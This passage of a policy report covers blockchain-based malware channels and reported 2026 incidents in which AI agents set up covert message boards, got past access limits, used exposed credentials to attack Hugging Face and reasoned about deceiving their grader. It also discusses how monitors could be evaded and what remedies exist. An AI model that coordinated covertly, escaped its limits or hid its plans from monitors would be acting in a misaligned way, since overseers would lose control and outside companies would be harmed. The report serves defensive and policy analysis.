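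Some companies want gateways to do more screening. Blockaid's *Why Chains Are Moving Policy and Threat Enforcement to the RPC Layer* promotes a filter that tests each transaction before it reaches the blockchain. This might catch an operator's update to a contract, but infected machines mostly send read requests, which are not transactions. Consensys' *Enabling a Collaborative Collective to Improve Security in Web3* proposes letting users choose which security companies protect their requests. That could help people avoid scams, but it would do little against malware, whose author could choose no protection.

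Even a cooperative company can block traffic only on its own servers. According to Netskope, malware called ChainDrop, which compromised more than 440 npm packages in August 2026, could read its contract through any of three gateways. An Aeternum sample that Unit 42 examined listed 21 gateway addresses at 16 domains. About half the addresses have names that refer to test networks, so fewer probably led to any given contract. Still, it would have changed little if one or two companies had refused to handle the malware's requests.

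### Labels on block explorers

A warning label on a blockchain explorer helps people who see it, such as someone about to send money to a contract. Labels did not protect ClearFake's victims in 2023, and Kojusner and colleagues reported the same weakness two years later. The labels could still serve as a shared list of suspicious addresses if gateway companies acted on them.

Most labels depend on somebody reporting the contract. *PhishingHook* (2025) tested 16 ways of automatically recognizing scam contracts from their compiled code, and suggests explorers such as Etherscan as possible customers. It reports high accuracy on these scam contracts, but the contracts Trend Micro found mostly just store text and return it on request, as many harmless contracts do. To recognize them, a detector would probably have to examine the stored text as well as the code.

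A blockchain explorer that answers lookups from software can refuse to return data as well as attach a label to it. UNC5342's malware obtained part of its code through explorers, so the companies running them could have refused to deliver it.

### Storage gateways, relays and software registries

A storage gateway can refuse to deliver files on a blocklist. IPFS identifies a file by its exact contents, so the blocklist reliably stops exact copies but misses changed ones. The blocked file stays on its provider's computer. DFINITY's rules for the web gateways to the Internet Computer work similarly, and owners can appeal to DFINITY if a block is wrong.

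Blocking an entire gateway does more damage. When Spain blocked an IPFS gateway in 2017 to stop a voting app, it also cut people off from every unrelated file they reached through that address.

The operator of a Nostr relay can delete a post and refuse further posts signed with the same key. However, a typical post is on many relays, and operators who run theirs as a hobby may not have time to investigate a complaint. Users can also switch relays, so a refusal does little to stop abuse, though it also does little harm if it was a mistake.

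Software registries can act before malware reaches a computer. Haynes notes that malicious npm packages of this type contain no malicious web address, so a scan for known bad domains finds nothing. But the packages still need a way to identify the attacker's contract or wallet, and a registry that learns of one can search for it in other packages. The six packages that Mascellino reported on all queried the same Ethereum wallet. Kojusner and colleagues report that one of UNC5342's contracts was also linked to an attack on npm packages in June 2025.

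Removing a package doesn't clean the computers that have already installed it. The registry also has to remove packages quickly, since malware such as CanisterWorm can spread to dozens of them within minutes.

### What investigators learn from the ledger

Defenders can read a public blockchain contract as easily as malware can. Netskope advises them to look up the entry that a suspicious program requested, because it often gives the current address of the attackers' server, which defenders can block. They have to do this while the entry is current. ChainDrop's operators, for example, have emptied their contract, although the blockchain's history still holds the earlier updates.

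That history permanently records the date of every update and payment, and Magee and colleagues used it to reconstruct UNC5142's campaign. The group funded its main wallet and created its main set of three contracts on November 24, 2024. On February 18, 2025, it created a second set and added money to the main wallet. It updated both sets on March 3. The coordinated dates, matching code, and shared source of funds supported Google's conclusion that one group ran both sets.

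The record also exposed the group's protective measures. In December 2024 the group began encrypting its fake notices, but it kept the key in one of the contracts, where investigators could read it. The address of the first contract that the hijacked pages read had to stay the same, so Google could publish it for other defenders to search for.

In the May 2026 case, Trend Micro found that a single wallet had created four contracts between May and September 2025. The attackers used one of them to list successful infections, so analysts could see that the campaign was still infecting victims. The list apparently included victims' internet addresses, which nobody can erase from the chain. All four contracts were still online when Trend Micro published its analysis. The company also noted that the test network made the operation harder to attribute. Test currency is free, so there may be no purchase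 to trace.

Smart contracts with similar code may come from different groups. Unit 42 concluded from similarities among the Aeternum contracts that a single group had been refining them, but the seller was also offering the full source code, so a buyer's contracts could look much the same.

Investigators can sometimes also identify who is behind an account. Crystal Intelligence's *How we proved North Korea’s blockchain malware campaign* (2025) describes one such case. Chainalysis argues that conventional security services can miss activity on blockchains, and that specialists can fill the gap. Both companies sell blockchain analysis, so they have an interest in promoting it. Chainalysis also reports that state-backed groups now account for most known malware activity of this kind. Police may be unable to arrest members of these groups even after investigators identify them.

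### If malware stopped using commercial gateways

The main objection to blocking gateways is that it works only while attackers depend on companies willing to block them. So far, nearly all attackers have depended on such companies. UNC5142, UNC5342, Aeternum and ChainDrop all read blockchains through commercial services or public servers, and Alex.Turing and Acey9 found that the Smargaft botnet also used an RPC server. Kimwolf is a partial exception because two samples of its malware also listed a gateway that the operators probably ran themselves.

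These cases are good evidence that blocking would disrupt the malware of the past three years, but weaker evidence that it would disrupt future malware. Security products find malware partly through its gateway traffic, so researchers may be missing operations that avoid gateways. Attackers have also had little reason to stop using gateways, because so many still serve them. Kojusner and colleagues thought that doing without the companies that run gateways would be cumbersome and risky for an attacker, which suggests that some would give up the method or make mistakes.

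For now, the larger problem is the number of commercial gateways attackers can choose from. Raghuprasad describes a partial precedent in which attackers disguised their traffic as visits to reputable sites hosted by large content-delivery companies, until major cloud providers and network carriers largely ended the practice by enforcing stricter rules. A few large companies could do that, but there are many more blockchain gateways, and some of their operators did not reply when Google contacted them.

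A company's network team can block every gateway it knows about without waiting for gateway operators to agree. That makes the company's own network the most dependable place to block this traffic today, but it doesn't protect devices elsewhere. Kimwolf, for example, ran on TV boxes in homes, where usually nobody is watching for unusual traffic.

### Which signals would reveal an AI agent

An AI agent that used a gateway would contact the same servers as malware, so the destination is still a useful signal, especially when the agent's task has nothing to do with blockchains. Some agents have a legitimate reason to use these services. Developers are building agents that make payments from cryptocurrency wallets, and a programmer may ask a coding agent to test blockchain software.

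The type of program is a much less reliable guide, because agents do much of their work through scripts and command-line tools. Netskope's test would therefore classify many legitimate agents as malware. Elastic's rule already covers Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in AI. If an agent in one of them read data from Ethereum and then edited a script, it could trigger the rule while doing what its user wanted. The rule may therefore produce more false alarms on computers where agents write code.

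Signals that depend on known malware would work poorly against AI agents. Unit 42 could recognize Aeternum's contracts because the malware's samples all called the same function. But an agent may write new code for each task, and a contract it created would not be on any blocklist until somebody found and reported it.

Defenders might catch some scripts by looking for requests at regular intervals, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the script. Haynes reports that GlassWorm checked its Solana wallet every five seconds. The script that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines in July 2026 checked for commands at the same interval, although it used an ordinary dataset rather than a blockchain. But an agent that only needed its old notes might read them once, which would look like any other lookup.

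A malware entry often decodes to a web address or a piece of code, which software can recognize. An agent's notes could be ordinary prose, which a person or another AI model would have to interpret. An investigator might learn far more from unencrypted notes than from a server address.

Defenders would not have found the message boards of 2026 by monitoring gateways, because the agents used ordinary websites and servers. Detecting that traffic would require something closer to Elastic's broader rule, which produces many false alarms.

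Writing to a blockchain would be a stronger signal than reading from one. Infected machines in the documented cases generally only read, while an agent that saved its own notes would have to submit and pay for a transaction, which would be visible at the gateway. A company that had given its agents no wallet would have good reason to investigate the transaction. A filter like Blockaid's would also check it, but mainly for scams, attacks and forbidden payments, which a page of notes might not resemble.

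## What AI developers, hosting companies and governments can do

A developer can end its agent's run, and a hosting company can close the account the agent runs on. Both measures work whichever channel the agent uses, so they could have stopped the message boards of 2026.

### Keeping runs apart

The agents in OpenAI's July tests could read one another's messages because they shared one package repository. A developer can close this kind of channel by giving every run its own copy of a service, or by making the shared copy read-only.

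Read-only access is hard to guarantee. OpenAI meant the agents that posted on DseWiki to have only read access to the internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The article advises companies to limit which sites agents can contact, log what they send, and test whether they could use an approved tool to leave messages. Partial restrictions may not work for long. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI withdrew a login that its agents had shared and limited what they could request from the repository, but the agents soon started new boards.

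Developers can also watch for unexpected writes. OpenAI's agents were only supposed to download from the repository, so any file they added was a warning sign. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents added the first such file on April 20, which was 22 days before the first message. An alert about that file might have led staff to close the channel before agents used it to communicate. The same alert would be much less useful on a code-sharing site, where agents routinely write files.

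Someone also has to act on the alert. On June 27, OpenAI's responders recognized the message board but let the test continue. After ending a run, a developer also has to revoke the passwords and keys the agents held, because a later run may find them.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes changes to isolation, monitoring, training and incident response. Some were still under way, and the report's lists of "changes made" include tools that the company had not finished developing.

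OpenAI is restricting its research systems to an approved list of outside destinations. It bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, though some are allowed to use a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Each high-risk test must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from its physical host, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these tests share.

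AI monitors now read agents' written reasoning and actions in more of OpenAI's training and testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff made the opposite choice on June 27. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

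The main message board in July began at about 400 messages an hour. If the new procedure had worked as planned, it would have stopped the agents within an hour, after a few hundred messages instead of tens of thousands.

The changes to training address the agents' habit of looking for such boards. OpenAI believes the habit began with an official tool that lets agents share work, because training with that tool rewarded cooperation and the models then also cooperated in places where nobody had approved it. The company is now expanding its training on messages from unverified channels. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as teaching models to distrust instructions from other agents outside sanctioned channels.

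If the training works, an agent should also distrust instructions that an earlier run left in a smart contract. It might still use a password it found there, or leave notes of its own. A developer can train only its own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove the caution.

### Evidence that the changes work

OpenAI reports three encouraging results from its own tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each July run that OpenAI tested. In preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure less than one percent as often with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product as without them.

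The first two results show that the new systems can recognize an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely. They are weaker evidence that the systems would catch the next incident, which may look different, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Detection was also easier because the models wrote with unusual openness in their reasoning about trying to deceive the program that graded them. A model that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be harder to catch.

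The third result is large, but it applies to safeguards that OpenAI deliberately left out in July to measure the models' full hacking ability. Future tests of that ability will probably leave some of them out too, so they will depend more on isolation. Outsiders cannot easily check the comparison because OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

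For the training against unapproved channels, OpenAI reports no results at all.

### What hosting and model companies must do, and what they may do

Companies that rent out computers or run models can check who their customers are, close accounts and warn one another, but the law requires only part of this.

| Measure | Required by law | Mostly voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers | US companies may not serve people or organizations under US sanctions | Other identity checks by cloud and AI companies |
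| Closing accounts | EU hosts can become liable if they know about illegal content and leave it up | Closing an account for breaking the company's own rules |
| Reporting abuse | EU hosts must tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety; EU cloud companies must report significant incidents affecting their own services | Warning other companies about an agent or a stolen account |
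| Assessing models | Providers of the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Similar checks on less capable models |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give the public a way to report illegal content, but does not require them to search for it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models, but the proposal itself was not binding.

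Identity checks would be a real obstacle for an agent trying to open its own account, since every model in the RepliBench tests failed a simulated one. But they don't stop an agent from using the account of a customer who has already passed them, as OpenAI's agents did with exposed Hugging Face credentials. The host would then have to notice unusual activity on the account, and the customer might report it first.

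Sharing reports of abuse could help a developer learn sooner that its own agents are responsible. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI took three more days to connect the attack with its own tests. If Hugging Face had routinely sent AI developers the technical traces of such attacks, OpenAI might have recognized its agents sooner.

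### Court-authorized seizures

A court can order a company to hand over a server or a domain name, as in most botnet takedowns since 2013. Courts could issue the same kind of order for machines that agents rent. Hijacked machines are harder to seize this way because they belong to many innocent owners.

Since December 2016, a single US federal judge has been able to authorize remote searches of hacked computers spread across five or more judicial districts. Investigators might previously have needed a warrant in each district. The FBI used this power against the Kelihos botnet in 2017. In 2021, a Texas court went further by letting the FBI delete attackers' programs from hundreds of email servers in the United States without first asking the owners. Police could presumably seek a similar order to remove copies of an AI agent.

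Such an order would not reach computers abroad, such as Kimwolf's command servers in Russia. The 2016 rule also covers only machines that someone has damaged without permission, so it would not apply to a person who chose to run an uncontrolled agent on their own computer. Police would need evidence of some other crime.

### Sanctions and Van Loon v. Treasury

Sanctions seem well suited to a ledger that no court can seize, because they act on people and companies. In August 2022, the US Treasury added the smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum, to its sanctions list, so Americans could no longer legally use them. Users of the service paid cryptocurrency into a shared pool and withdrew it to a different account, which made the money hard to trace. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean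 hackers.

The contracts kept running. The sanctions had their effect through companies, and the gateway providers Infura and Alchemy reportedly began refusing requests for them.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over the sanctions. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on November 26, 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up the ability to change Tornado Cash's main contracts, in a procedure that involved more than 1,000 volunteers. After that, nobody could alter or remove the contracts, or stop anyone, including the sanctioned hackers, from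 using them. The court held that these immutable contracts were not property, so the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and that Congress would have to close any gap in the law.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. The following month the district court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

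The ruling covers only contracts that nobody controls. The malware operators in the cases above needed to change what their contracts returned, and kept an account that could do so. A court might well treat such a contract as property. The Treasury would still have to name a foreign owner, and an AI agent cannot own property under American law. The Treasury could sanction a foreign person or group behind the agent, but would have a weak case if an American had started the agent or if nobody knew who had.

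### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, considers a far worse case, in which an AI system has spread around the world or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer looked for responses that the United States could carry out quickly, alone and with global reach.

| Option | Intended effect | Why it might fail | Side effects |
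|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground | Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can predict the real damage | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | The AI can no longer spread or coordinate its copies | The internet has too many routes and too many owners | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure |
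| Specialized AI tools | Programs compete with the AI for computing power, or find and remove it | The tools are speculative | The tools could themselves get out of control |

A single nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless metal-clad building cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers may be among the better-protected targets. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

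An internet shutdown could target the system that routes traffic, the system that translates names into addresses, or the physical connections. The name system may be the most practical target, because twelve organizations run its central servers and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could store the addresses it needed. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though Vermeer doubts that this would stop the AI.

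Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without going online. It would not erase a ledger either, because computers that held the record would still have it when the network came back.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center. Vermeer suggests these would probably be better whenever authorities can identify the target. None of the agents documented in 2026 came close to requiring more drastic measures.

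Identifying the target may be the harder part. RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was working out who was behind the attack. For earlier preparation, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger safety cultures at AI developers and in government, and systems built to be secure from the start.

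### Why OpenAI did not report DseWiki sooner

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but said nothing publicly about DseWiki until outside researchers published their findings on September 4. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about DseWiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

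OpenAI said the two incidents belonged to different categories. The Hugging Face attack had harmed another company's security, so staff followed the usual procedure for a security incident. They treated the wiki as a research finding about misalignment, similar to others OpenAI had already published. The company added that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting such behavior.

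OpenAI had, however, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties under the AI Act, including the duty to report serious incidents. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Reports go to the authorities, not to the public. The Next Web accepts that a neglected wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, so the gap OpenAI described also exists in the European rules.

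California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, probably has a similar gap. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most of the incidents it defines involve death or injury. On May 28, four days after agents began posting on DseWiki, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices matched the California law and the EU code.

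OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 12 days after the researchers' report. The framework sets out which examples the company will disclose and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports of worrying behavior from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for employees to raise safety problems internally.

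OpenAI's framework is better than silence, but it is voluntary, so the company can change it or decide that an awkward case falls outside it. Employees and users can now also report suspected violations of the AI Act through confidential channels opened by the European Commission, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

### The European Commission's inquiries

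The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand technical records, examine models, question staff, order changes, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Providers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among them.

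Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were talking to both companies in July. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to developers it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

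In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of an EU investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

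The term "investigation" was legally premature. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

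Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no case, because both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The argument is strongest for the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The argument may also apply to the Act's duty to report serious incidents, which Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* is also tied to market access.

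Bloomberg's sources reply that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On this view, the Commission would be examining whether a company that sells advanced models in Europe had properly assessed the dangers of developing them, not regulating the experiment itself. This argument is more persuasive for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, which was on the market by late August, than for a prototype that no customer would ever use.

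The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape hardly counts as such testing, even though the agents attacked real companies. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and advance approval from the authorities.

Apollo Research instead reads the Act as applying once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. On that reading, the Act could cover a prototype that employees relied on for daily work. But OpenAI describes the prototype in question as a model under research and evaluation, and Apollo Research agrees that activities before any deployment are exempt.

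If the exemption holds, the AI Act would not cover the Hugging Face test, in which agents ran with fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI offers its customers. Other laws would still apply, including those against breaking into computers. The Next Web reports that 15 US states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved. It also says California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the attack.
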